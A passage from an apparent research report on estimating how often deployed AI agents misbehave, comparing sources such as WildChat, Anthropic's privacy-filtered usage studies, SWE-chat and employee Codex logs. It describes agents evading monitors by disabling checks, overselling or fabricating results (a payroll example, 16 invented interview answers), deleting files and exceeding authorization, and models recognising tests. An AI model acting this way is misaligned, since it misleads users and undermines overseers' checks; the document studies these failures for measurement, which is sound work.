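Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat does badly here because it contains few conversations with tools, background work or multi-step tasks. This is plausible but may not explain the whole gap. Tools are also hard to simulate, and OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was far too low even with recent ChatGPT conversations. Comparing WildChat's errors in these six categories with those from recent ChatGPT data would be a fairer measure of its weakness.

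WildChat did work for at least one behavior on the list, calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 introduced this behavior long after the WildChat conversations took place, yet resampling them with GPT-5.1 produced it at a rate similar to its rate in real traffic. An old conversation can expose a new failure if it contains the kind of request that triggers it, such as arithmetic.

The test also compares fairly similar traffic, because the production rates came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex. OpenAI compared old chats with newer chats in which the model used tools more, not with sessions in which an agent makes hundreds of tool calls in a company's code. None of the 19 categories covers an agent deleting files or exceeding its permissions. The error from using WildChat to estimate those failures in Codex could be much larger than in this test, but nobody has measured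 it. Williams and colleagues say that more agentic settings would need a separate validation.

Sheahan and Carroll would like AI companies to validate public datasets of agentic work against their private records. Someone would first have to collect a representative dataset, and people are probably less willing to publish a long session involving their employer's files than a short chat with a free chatbot.

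### WildChat's agreement with Petri

One result seems to suggest that ordinary chats reveal more about high-stakes behavior than the agentic errors imply. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four AI companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. The resulting ranking of the models closely matched one from Petri, an auditing tool built to provoke serious misbehavior.

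With the tool Anthropic describes in *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a short description of a scenario, and one model, the auditor, acts it out with the model under test, inventing the users, files and tools as it goes. A judge then scores the transcript. In one scenario, an AI system that reviews hospital cases finds a memo revealing that administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatment. It also has access to a settings file that would let it disable their oversight.

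The Petri scores came from a chart in Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs (a rank correlation of 0.973). Some points on the chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they were. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the order, but that doesn't rule out this bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

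Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. The optimistic one is that behavior in WildChat reflects a model's safety more broadly, including in high-stakes situations. If so, a model that bluffs about a recipe would also be more likely to hide a mistake in a company's accounts, and researchers could learn something about dangerous agentic behavior from harmless chats.

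The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends heavily on ordinary failures, such as inventing facts, complying too readily or following instructions badly, so it would agree with any other measure of the same failures. In that case the match provides little evidence about sabotage or self-preservation, and a model could rank well on both measures while having a rare and dangerous tendency.

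Petri's design makes the cautious explanation more plausible. Anthropic deliberately made its "misaligned behavior" score a catch-all for anything concerning, and notes that many scenarios don't try to elicit the behavior being scored. Models can also recognize an invented scenario as a test, a problem Anthropic (2026) tried to reduce in Petri 2.0 by making the transcripts more realistic. Leike thinks this recognition had only a minor effect on the scores of Anthropic's models, but says he can't speak for other companies' models.

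Release dates could also explain part of the agreement. Leike's chart shows models from several companies becoming more aligned during 2025, so any measure on which newer models do better would produce a similar ranking. A more informative test would compare WildChat with Petri's separate scores for behaviors such as self-preservation, using models released at about the same time.

Even if the optimistic explanation is right, it only supports ranking models, not estimating how often they misbehave. Anthropic itself says that Petri's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms. A company choosing a model to run its payments could use the ranking to pick the one that is probably safer, but wouldn't know whether to expect an unauthorized payment once in a thousand jobs or once in a million.

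## Anthropic's usage studies: consumer conversations and single API calls

WildChat lets outsiders read every conversation, but its users are unusual. In 2026, three outside research groups wrote questions about recent Claude conversations. Anthropic ran the questions on its own servers and gave the researchers only descriptions and counts. This let them study the traffic of a major commercial product, though privacy filters first removed much of what was rare.

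The arrangement relies on Anthropic Insights, a tool Anthropic introduced in 2024 as Clio. Anthropic's own teams use it too, so its limits also affect what the company publishes about how people use Claude.

### How Anthropic Insights works

A study starts with a sample of conversations and a fixed list of questions, such as what task the user is working on or whether Claude ever disagrees with the user. Claude reads each conversation and answers every question. If the answers are numbers or multiple-choice options, the software counts them.

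To sort open-ended answers, the software first converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the embeddings into clusters, and Claude writes a title and a short description for each. A researcher might learn that 2% of conversations were about fixing websites, without seeing any of those conversations.

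Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of privacy protection. Claude leaves private details out of its answers, and later out of the cluster descriptions. The software discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small organization, such as a 15-person business. In a test on 5,000 raw conversations, about 10% contained private information, but none of the final descriptions did.

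The 2024 paper left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, but it may have covered individual users better than OpenAI's deployment simulation did. Anthropic relied on a part of its privacy policy that lets it analyze aggregated and anonymized use, so a random sample of Free and Pro conversations could include people who had never agreed to training. OpenAI's consent filter would have removed those people. Publishing only aggregates may let a company study users whose individual conversations it couldn't replay.

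### What the minimum cluster size hides

The minimum cluster size protects people and small firms from exposure, but it also removes an agent's worst failure if it happened only once.

Suppose a cluster needs at least 50 conversations. In a sample of 250,000, a behavior found in one in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times, too few for its own cluster. It would have to occur in about one in 5,000 to reach the minimum.

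A sample ten times larger would contain about 250 cases, which is plenty, but the software also requires a minimum number of accounts. If all 250 cases came from three accounts, it would still discard the cluster. Larger samples therefore help reveal failures that affect many users occasionally, but do little to reveal those that affect a few users often. Some high-stakes failures are probably of the second kind, because relatively few customers let a model move money or change medical records.

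A failure can also be hidden in a large cluster, because the clusters depend on the question. If the question is about the user's task, a conversation in which Claude deleted files while fixing a website belongs with other conversations about fixing websites, and the cluster's title would probably not mention the deletion. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster per question, though Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

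Asking about the behavior directly works better. For example, a researcher could ask whether Claude did something the user had forbidden, with "yes", "no" and "unclear" as the possible answers. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories like these to estimate prevalence, and using open-ended clusters only to show what each category contains.

The minimum can still hide a small category, but researchers can sometimes recover its size by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must be in the hidden "high" category. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy violation in itself, and it would be useful for a prevalence study, which may need the hidden number. But the researcher would not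 learn what happened in that conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones, and that it can't prove a behavior is absent. Finding no cluster of agents deleting databases is some evidence that such deletions are uncommon, but it doesn't mean they never happen.

Anthropic's safety staff use Clio under different rules when they investigate abuse. They turn off the minimum cluster size and can trace results back to individual accounts. They also include some API traffic, though not from certain customers with zero retention agreements. In October 2024, after Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, they ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. The paper describes this analysis but gives no rates from it. A few Anthropic employees may therefore be able to see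 rare agentic failures that the company's published studies can't show.

### The pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR

The 2026 pilot gave each outside group results from about 250,000 conversations in April and May. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied Claude.ai, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied Claude Code. All the conversations came from Free, Pro and Max users, and Anthropic again left out Team, Enterprise and API customers.

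METR's sample was also limited to people who had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The appendix mentions no such restriction for the two Claude.ai samples.

METR used 250,000 conversations to study time savings, not misbehavior. It compared how long tasks took with different Claude models to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time. Researchers could use a similar sample to study how often Claude Code falsely claims to have finished a job, but only among individual subscribers who had opted in.

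The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude and how their feelings relate to its behavior. It found, for instance, that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. Stanford's study, on how people work with AI, is the most informative about high-stakes use.

#### Consequential work in consumer chats

According to Anthropic's summary of the pilot, the Stanford researchers found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of conversations. They defined a task as consequential if it affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. Consequential tasks were most common when people sought professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

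This is evidence against treating consumer chat as low-stakes. If ChatGPT's users are similar to Claude's, OpenAI's sample of ordinary chats includes many conversations where a false answer could cost someone money or damage a legal case.

However, the definition is broad enough to include an apology to a neighbor, which affects another person but rarely does lasting harm if badly worded. The figure also depends on Claude's judgment of each conversation.

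The time of year may have raised Stanford's figure slightly. Anthropic (2026) reports in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The pilot's samples are from April and May, but the appendix doesn't give exact dates. Even if Stanford's sample included the deadline, tax questions alone probably wouldn't explain a figure above 50%.

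A consequential chat also differs from high-stakes agentic use because the person chatting usually has a chance to catch a mistake. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations in the Stanford study, the user set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted Claude's output before using it. Someone who gets bad advice about a contract may still show the contract to a lawyer, but an agent with access to a firm's bank account can make a payment before anyone reads its reasoning.

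#### What Anthropic removed before sharing the results

Anthropic staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it. They redacted or removed 1.9% of Stanford's clusters, covering 4.28% of its conversations. For Oxford, the shares were 3.33% of clusters and 3.85% of conversations, and for METR, they were 1.8% of clusters and 2.96% of conversations. The Oxford figures exclude one question that Anthropic dropped because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

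Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described misuse. It disclosed what people were trying to do but not how they got around Claude's safeguards.

Even losses this small can matter for a rare behavior. Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.1% of the conversations outside the 4.28% that Anthropic redacted or removed for Stanford. The rate in the full sample is then about 0.096% if the behavior never occurs in that 4.28%, and about 4.4% if it occurs in all of it. Neither extreme is likely, but a model may well behave worse than usual when someone has defeated its safeguards. Outsiders can calculate this range because Anthropic published how much it removed.

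Future studies may reveal fewer rare behaviors because Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. If the minimum rose tenfold, a behavior would have to affect about ten times as many users in the same sample to get its own cluster. The plan is a response to a test by privacy researchers at Imperial College London, whom Anthropic asked to try to identify users from the published clusters. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

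The pilot also showed how hard it is to write good questions without seeing the conversations. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the original text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. The researchers couldn't read those conversations, so they had little chance of noticing such errors themselves.

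Anthropic warns against using the clusters to make strong claims about how common different harms are. The cluster descriptions tend to make minor problems sound serious, and if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. So although the pilot gave outsiders much better access to consumer traffic, it did not produce a misbehavior rate for that traffic.

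### Single API calls and whole coding sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers some of the business traffic that the pilot excluded. It combines the sample of about a million API tool calls with data from Claude Code. The API sample covers thousands of customers but shows only one action at a time. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a whole session because it built the product.

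Claude judges each API call using only that call and the history before it, so it can often recognize a dangerous command but may miss a problem that depends on what the agent does later or on a different request.

#### A failure that no single call reveals

Suppose a company builds a coding agent on Claude's API, and an engineer asks it to fix the export feature in a payroll system. The agent works in four steps.

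1. It finds that a permission check is blocking its tests.
2. It turns the check off and notes that it will turn it back on after testing.
3. It repairs the feature and runs the tests, which pass.
4. It tells the engineer that the feature works and that all the security settings are back in place.

In fact, the agent never turned the check back on, so any employee can now download everyone's salary.

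If Anthropic's sample includes the call that turned off the check, the judge sees a plausible reason and a promise to reverse the change. Programmers often turn off checks temporarily. If the sample includes the final test run, the judge can see that the check is still off, but the agent could be about to restore it, because nothing in the record shows that this was the last tool call.

The false report in step 4 is an ordinary message, so it can't be one of the items in a sample of tool calls. A judge could examine each tool call in the job separately and find nothing wrong. Someone who read the whole session would find both the missing permission check and the lie about it.

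Splitting a job across requests creates a similar problem. For example, a user might tell an agent never to send a client's bank details outside the firm, and the agent saves the details in a shared notes file. The next day, a separate request includes the notes but not the instruction, and the agent emails the details to a supplier. Neither request breaks a rule that appears in its own history, so the violation can be seen only by connecting the two, which Anthropic has no reliable way to do.

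#### What the API sample can show

Single calls are still useful for learning what agents do. Around 8,000 of the sampled calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible actions. Some clusters involved retrieving patients' medical records or deploying fixes to live web applications. Anthropic scored how risky each action was but didn't measure how often Claude took an action it shouldn't have, so the study gives no misbehavior rate, even for the traffic it covers.

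The published risk scores can also hide unusual calls because they are averages for whole clusters. On Anthropic's scale from 1 to 10, a cluster with 99 calls scored 1 and one call scored 10 would average 1.09, so the most dangerous call in the sample could be in a cluster with a very low score.

Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. The true shares are probably lower, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks are also likely to take more steps, so a single call shows less of the work when a person is less likely to be watching.

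#### What the Claude Code sessions leave out

Seeing a whole Claude Code session would solve the problem in the payroll example. But Claude Code is one product, and people overwhelmingly use it for software engineering, which accounts for nearly 50% of tool calls on the public API. The rest includes work in customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, and Anthropic can't follow that work from start to finish.

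Even for Claude Code, Anthropic's main studies cover only interactive use, in which a person gives instructions during the session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It excludes non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity.

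Non-interactive use presumably includes jobs that a script starts at night or whenever someone changes the code. A user may not be there to object when the agent makes a mistake, so these sessions could have a different misbehavior rate. They would also be harder to study with a method that relies on users' complaints.

The interactive sessions include long stretches of independent work. A typical session has about four turns, and each instruction leads to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The share of sessions devoted to operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21% over the seven months. A sample from October would therefore understate how often Claude Code could have broken a live system in April.

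### How consumer and API use differ

The Economic Index shows that people use Claude differently in consumer conversations and through the API, so a misbehavior rate from consumer conversations may not be a good guide to API traffic. Its API figures cover Anthropic's "first-party" API, where customers' software connects to Anthropic directly. They exclude traffic through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex, two cloud services that resell access to Claude, so they don't represent all business use.

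| Measure | Claude.ai | First-party API |
|---|---|---|
| Automated use, September 2025 report | About 50% | 77% of business uses |
| Tasks more common than on the other route, September 2025 report | Education and writing | Coding and office administration |
| Ten most common tasks as a share of use, February 2026 | 19% | 33% |
| Change in the share of computer and mathematical tasks, August 2025 to February 2026 | Down 18% | Up 14% |

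The first two rows come from Anthropic's September 2025 report. Anthropic classifies use as automated when the user hands Claude a task and contributes little more, for example by asking for a translation. It classifies use as augmented when the two work together, for example by revising a draft several times.

The other rows come from the March edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026), which covers the week of February 5 to 12. In that week, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal and 12% were coursework. On the API, two kinds of work had at least doubled their share in three months: sales outreach, such as drafting cold emails, and automated trading, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments. Errors in automated trading could be expensive, but a sample of Claude.ai conversations would contain few of them.

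The 77% figure is probably out of date. The March report says that automation fell sharply on the API. PPC Land, a trade publication, attributes the fall to a change in how the workflows were classified, and notes that augmented use on Claude.ai barely changed, from 52% in November to 53% in February. Anthropic still describes API work as far more likely to consist of direct instructions, with less need for a person to stay involved.

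The growth of Claude Code also complicates the comparison. Claude Code makes up a large part of the API sample, so the API column includes programmers working interactively as well as companies' automated systems. It also splits a job into smaller API calls, and Anthropic's system labels these as distinct tasks, which gives long programming jobs extra weight here too.

These studies show that Anthropic can ask predetermined questions about API traffic. For its January edition, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude about the difficulty, purpose and success of anonymized API transcripts as well as Claude.ai conversations. Asking about misbehavior seems technically possible too, although it would miss failures like the one in the payroll example. Anthropic would also have to decide whether its agreements with business customers allow it to publish the answers.

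#### Why matching the tasks isn't enough

A researcher with only consumer data might try to correct for these differences by giving more weight to the conversations that most resemble API use. Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.2% of automated Claude.ai conversations and 0.1% of the others. If half of all conversations are automated, the overall rate is 0.15%. Raising the automated share to 77%, the API's share in the September 2025 report, increases the estimate to 0.177%.

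This correction is small, and it assumes that automated work has the same misbehavior rate on the API as on Claude.ai. A request to translate a letter and an agent that trades shares overnight could both count as automated, but they give the model very different opportunities to do harm.

Matching the conversations by task would help, but the June report suggests that a large difference in how people supervise the model would remain. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a five-point scale, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more to Claude Code on the same tasks, and the rest came from differences in what they asked Claude to produce.

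Claude Code users also chose Opus, Anthropic's more powerful class of models, much more often. But among conversations with Sonnet, a less powerful class, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so the choice of model doesn't explain most of the gap.

In the report's example, writing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but only a single human prompt in Claude Code. If the model invents a quotation, the chat user has a dozen chances to question it before the post is finished, while the Claude Code user may first see it in the final draft.

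## Coding agents: volunteers' public repositories and laboratory employees

To catch a coding agent lying about its work, a researcher needs the whole session and preferably the code as it stood at the time. API traffic doesn't reliably provide either. Researchers can get much more of this material from two unusual groups, open-source developers who publish their sessions and employees of AI companies, which can keep both the transcripts and the code.

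### Developers who publish their sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers had installed a tool from Entire.io. The tool records their work with coding agents and saves the record in the repository. By September 2026 the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and about 2 million tool calls. Claude Code accounts for about 69% of the sessions.

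These records are unusually complete. They contain the prompts, the agent's replies, its tool calls and the tool outputs. More than 6,600 sessions also include some of the agent's reasoning. If an agent claims that all tests passed, a judge can check the record for the test run.

The dataset covers only developers who use Entire.io's tool in public repositories and choose to share their logs. Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters, note that proprietary company code is missing, and warn that their findings may not generalize. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository and are therefore work on the logging tool itself.

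The tool also misses some failures. It saves a session's log when the developer commits code (saves a set of changes to the project's history). If the developer gives up and throws away everything the agent did, the log never reaches the public repository. A language model rated the sessions in the dataset and gave them an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6.

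The effect on a measured rate of dishonesty is harder to predict. Developers who catch the agent lying may abandon the session, which removes the lie from the data, while those who believe the lie will probably commit the code and so keep it in. SWE-chat may therefore overrepresent convincing lies relative to clumsy ones, and the overall rate could be too high or too low.

The remaining sessions are also missing some evidence. Baumann and colleagues don't collect images, and they remove personal details and credentials before releasing the data. In one of their examples, an agent reports a successful fix and the developer replies with a screenshot showing that the feature is still broken. A judge working from the released data would have only the text.

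Baumann and colleagues provide one partial check on how typical these developers are. They compared the developers' Claude Code sessions with Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which draws on a much wider group of users. Turn lengths were broadly similar, but Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns in SWE-chat, much less often than Anthropic had reported. The developers may give clearer instructions than most people, or the two studies may count these stops differently.

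The mix of developers is also changing quickly. Between the first release in April 2026 and the September version, the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The share of agent-written code that ended up in commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better agents, new developers and the different mix of products may each explain part of that increase.

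### Adding SpecStory's chat histories

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports conversations with coding agents as text files. The researchers searched GitHub for exports that developers had added to public repositories. The SpecStory sessions run from September 2024 to April 2026 and come from 1,441 repositories, none of which is in the SWE-chat part of the sample.

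SpecStory mainly adds people who use an agent inside a code editor such as Cursor. The SWE-chat sessions come from agents that developers run from the command line, where they often hand over larger jobs.

Developers visibly corrected or objected to the agent's work 0.132 times per message in editor sessions, but only 0.051 times in command-line sessions. A study with only the command-line sessions would have reported less than half the editor rate.

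The lower rate doesn't mean that command-line agents are safer. When they damaged something, 7.8% of the damage was to external systems, compared with 1.6% in editor sessions, and 31.0% was to the wider project (for example, through a commit to the wrong branch), compared with 12.7%. The paper warns that the two groups also use different agents for different tasks, so the interface may not be the cause.

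Agents caused damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 of the 16,118 episodes of misalignment identified. In most of these, the agent went beyond what the developer had authorized, for instance by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting unsaved work. The count is rough because the judge matched human experts on the severity of damage only 64% of the time. It also includes only cases in which the developer objected in the chat, and someone who has just lost a day's work may well close the agent and start restoring files instead.

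The paper lists limits similar to SWE-chat's. The developers in its data are early adopters who agreed to public logging, and the data underrepresents private projects, work inside organizations and weaker agents. It also captures ignored instructions, which developers often complain about, more completely than small bugs.

Additional sessions from the same project provide less information than sessions from different projects, because misalignment in one session is correlated with misalignment in the next. Within repositories, 51.9% of sessions that followed one with misalignment also contained it, compared with 33.6% of sessions that followed one without.

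### Severe misbehavior in 8,600 transcripts

The Docent team at Transluce, an AI research organization, wrote *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The team used a language model judge to look for two behaviors in about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own use of coding agents. This method doesn't depend on developers' complaints.

Overselling means that the agent gives the user a materially better picture of its work than the evidence in the session supports. Monitor evasion means that the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. The check could be an automated test, a required code review or a rule that a person must approve the change.

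A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Flagrant cases included those where the agent persisted after the user objected or its reasoning showed that it knew a claim was false. A case had serious consequences if, for example, unreviewed code reached a live system or the agent hid an irreversible operation.

In one severe case of overselling, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a product's design. The interview tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up all 16 and saved them as the user's decisions, and the user later asked where they had come from. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link as verified although it couldn't see the page where the link was supposed to appear. It had good reason to think the link was there, and the user could easily check.

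The researchers mainly tried to avoid false accusations of severe misbehavior. They tested their instructions for the judge on 100 random sessions, read cases it had marked as severe, and compared its answers with a small hand-labeled set. For each severe case, a different model then made the strongest argument for the agent's innocence and decided whether the original verdict should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions.

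| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |

The SWE-chat rates come from 4,990 sessions for monitor evasion and 4,788 for overselling. The Transluce rates come from 3,671 and 3,627.

The post's conclusion applies the 1.9% and 1.8% figures to all 8,600 transcripts, but its charts show they describe only SWE-chat. Combining the two sources would give about 1.1% for each behavior. That number wouldn't be very useful, because it depends on how many sessions the researchers happened to take from each source.

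The severe rates may be too low even for the sessions they cover. The judge could mark a case as severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence, and it treated anything unknown as not severe. Without the full codebase, the researchers often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. They also found it hard to detect lies by omission, such as calling work ready without mentioning that a required review hadn't happened.

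However, some cases may be false alarms. One agent repeatedly overrode a project's protections, and the user kept asking it for more changes. The researchers suggest that such users may have found it convenient to skip the usual process.

#### One user and almost half the cases

A single developer accounts for 41 of the approximately 95 severe cases of monitor evasion in SWE-chat, a total inferred from the published rate. Without those 41, about 54 cases would remain, or 1.1% of the 4,990 sessions. The rate for everyone else would be somewhat higher, because the 4,990 sessions include this developer's.

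If the 4,990 sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 1.9% would run from about 1.5% to 2.3%. Leaving out one person's cases moves the estimate well outside that range. The number of developers in the sample and how evenly the sessions are spread among them therefore matter at least as much as the number of sessions.

The post suggests that this developer stands out because the sessions contained explicit rules about code review. Many coding sessions have no checks for an agent to evade. This developer's agents may have been unusually disobedient, or they may have been ordinary agents that had more rules to break.

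#### Why Transluce's own rates are so much lower

In Transluce's own traffic, the researchers found at most one severe case of monitor evasion and a handful of severe cases of overselling. Even mild overselling was about one-sixth as common as in SWE-chat.

The post doesn't explain this gap. Transluce's staff study how AI systems misbehave, so they may write clearer instructions or watch their agents more closely. They may also give agents easier tasks, use newer models, or have fewer formal review rules in their projects. If clearer instructions explain the gap, other companies could copy them. If easier tasks explain it, the low rate is weak evidence about harder work elsewhere.

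The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it appeared with the same judge and definitions. From Transluce's logs alone, a reader would conclude that severe misbehavior by coding agents is very rare, but from SWE-chat alone, they would expect each kind in roughly one session in 50.

#### Why the results can't rank models

The post also breaks down the SWE-chat results by model. The judge found overselling in 62.2% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 34.5% with Opus 4.6 and 17.4% with Opus 4.7. The researchers warn against using these figures to compare the models' honesty.

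Developers choose a model to suit the task. They might use a small, cheap model for quick fixes and a larger one for a difficult redesign, and these tasks offer different opportunities to oversell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* notes that only one system answered each prompt in the dataset, so the data don't show what another model would have done with the same request.

The samples are also small for most models. The Haiku figure comes from 37 sessions and the Opus 4.7 figure from 46, compared with 3,741 for Opus 4.6. The overall overselling rate therefore mostly reflects Opus 4.6, which is several versions behind Opus 5, the judge model.

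A few developers can also distort the comparison. Monitor evasion appeared in 6.0% of sessions with Opus 4.5 and 16.0% with Opus 4.6, but if the developer with the strict review rules mostly used Opus 4.6, part of the increase would reflect that person's projects. A fair comparison would give each model the same tasks, as the researchers suggest, and would need a realistic copy of the original agent's environment.

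### OpenAI employees' use of Codex

An AI company can build such a copy more easily for its own staff. Williams and colleagues used roughly 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex to test whether they could simulate agentic work realistically. They sampled at random, but only from records for which they had the full state of the code at the time.

That requirement limits the sample, and the paper doesn't report what share of employees' Codex use met it. Work outside a standard repository, such as a quick job on a temporary machine, is presumably less likely to qualify.

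Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.5 continue sessions that employees had begun with GPT-5.4, while another model simulated the tools. The simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code from the relevant time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

To test how realistic the results were, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation ran without the extra resources. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

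They also had GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions in the simulator, where it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real employee traffic. This suggests that researchers can simulate an agent's tools fairly realistically, at least for coding. But the original session is less useful as a guide when the new model takes a very different path, and a new kind of failure might well begin that way.

The method would be hard to apply to customers. OpenAI can match an employee's session to the code because it owns both. A bank that uses Codex on private code would have to either run the simulation itself or let OpenAI keep a copy of that code for each session.

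#### How employees differ from customers

Williams and colleagues present this work as a way to assess the risks of using a model inside the company. Employee traffic is the right sample for that purpose, but it is a much weaker basis for claims about customers.

The tasks are probably quite different. People who build AI systems spend much of their time on training code, experiments and internal tools. Their sessions may include plenty of difficult programming but few agents that process insurance claims or update a hospital's appointment system.

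How people use agents may matter even more than the subject matter. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher describes running agents for long periods without supervision on very large tasks whose results are hard to check. He thinks this makes misbehavior more common and more visible than in typical use. If many AI company employees work this way, their agents' rates of misbehavior could be higher than those of customers' agents. But the low rates in Transluce's own traffic are a reason not to assume this, because they show that people who work in AI evidently don't all get the same behavior from their agents.

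Employees' agents may also have access to more valuable systems than most volunteers' agents do. A customer's agent can have equally dangerous access, for example to payment systems or patients' records. A sample of employees' use could show that an agent rarely misuses its access to internal research tools, but provide little evidence about how it handles payments.

Companies can also give employees a model before its public release, when they may still be changing its instructions and safeguards. A rate measured then might not apply to the version that customers receive. But employee traffic may be the first place where anyone can see a new model misbehave.

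The consumer Claude Code sample that Anthropic analyzed for METR avoids some of these problems because it comes from individual subscribers in ordinary use, but that study measured time savings, not misbehavior. The published evidence on misbehavior in whole coding sessions comes largely from volunteers and from the staff of organizations that study AI.

### From public repositories to private company code

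Most companies keep their code private, and neither SWE-chat nor the SpecStory exports include it. Baumann and colleagues point out that agents may do worse on company code than on public code when it is old and undocumented, but better when it has well-organized internal libraries.

#### Access to live systems

A public repository normally doesn't contain customers' records or the passwords to a company's live systems, so an agent confined to one has fewer ways to cause serious harm. But agents often aren't confined to the repository; they run on a developer's computer and may be able to use whatever access the developer has. About 1.6% of the tool calls in SWE-chat, or more than 31,000, were network commands, such as those for connecting to another machine or transferring files. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* describes an agent that put the wrong page on a live website.

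Public projects can therefore reveal some of the failures that companies worry about, though usually with less at stake. The lower stakes affect the severe rates because Transluce's definition of severity depends partly on consequences. The same false report might be minor in a hobby project and severe in a payroll system. Even if agents behaved the same in both places, a company whose agents often work on live systems could have a severe rate higher than 1.8%.

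#### Permissions

The damage an agent can do also depends on its settings. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. OpenAI found that this happened most often when people gave Codex full access to their computer without a sandbox or automatic review of its actions. Sottiaux described the deletions as honest mistakes by the model.

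A large company may forbid settings that turn off an agent's protections, while someone working alone may use them to save time. The company's agents would then make the same mistake but delete fewer files. Other companies probably give agents broad access because the job requires it. To apply a rate measured in volunteers' sessions to a particular company, a researcher would need to know which permissions each session had.

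#### Code review

Companies often require a second person to approve code before it goes into a product. Many public projects have only one or two developers and no such rule. The extra review should stop more bad code, but it also gives an agent more checks to evade.

Suppose that 20% of SWE-chat sessions contain a check that an agent could evade. The overall rate of 1.9% for severe monitor evasion would then correspond to 9.5% of those sessions. If 80% of a company's sessions contain such a check and its agents behave the same way, severe evasion would occur in 7.6% of all its sessions, four times the SWE-chat rate.

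Now suppose the company's systems block nine in ten of these attempts because the agent's account doesn't have permission to change the review rules. Successful evasion would fall to 0.76% of sessions, less than half the SWE-chat rate. The agent's behavior is identical in both cases, so applying a public rate to a company requires knowing how many checks the company has and whether an agent can switch them off.

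#### People who watch the agent

The volunteers also supervise their agents closely. In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work after about half of their prompts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found that only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution visible in the conversation, and in 91.5% of those the agent corrected its work only after the developer objected. The paper concludes that developers bear much of the harm themselves before it spreads, and that this protection is unlikely to last as agents work for longer in the background.

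An early mistake that a volunteer would have corrected within minutes could affect everything an unattended agent does for the next several hours. Good automated tests would catch some of these mistakes, unless the agent has weakened the tests.

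## Zero data retention and the 2026 dispute over logging the strongest Claude models

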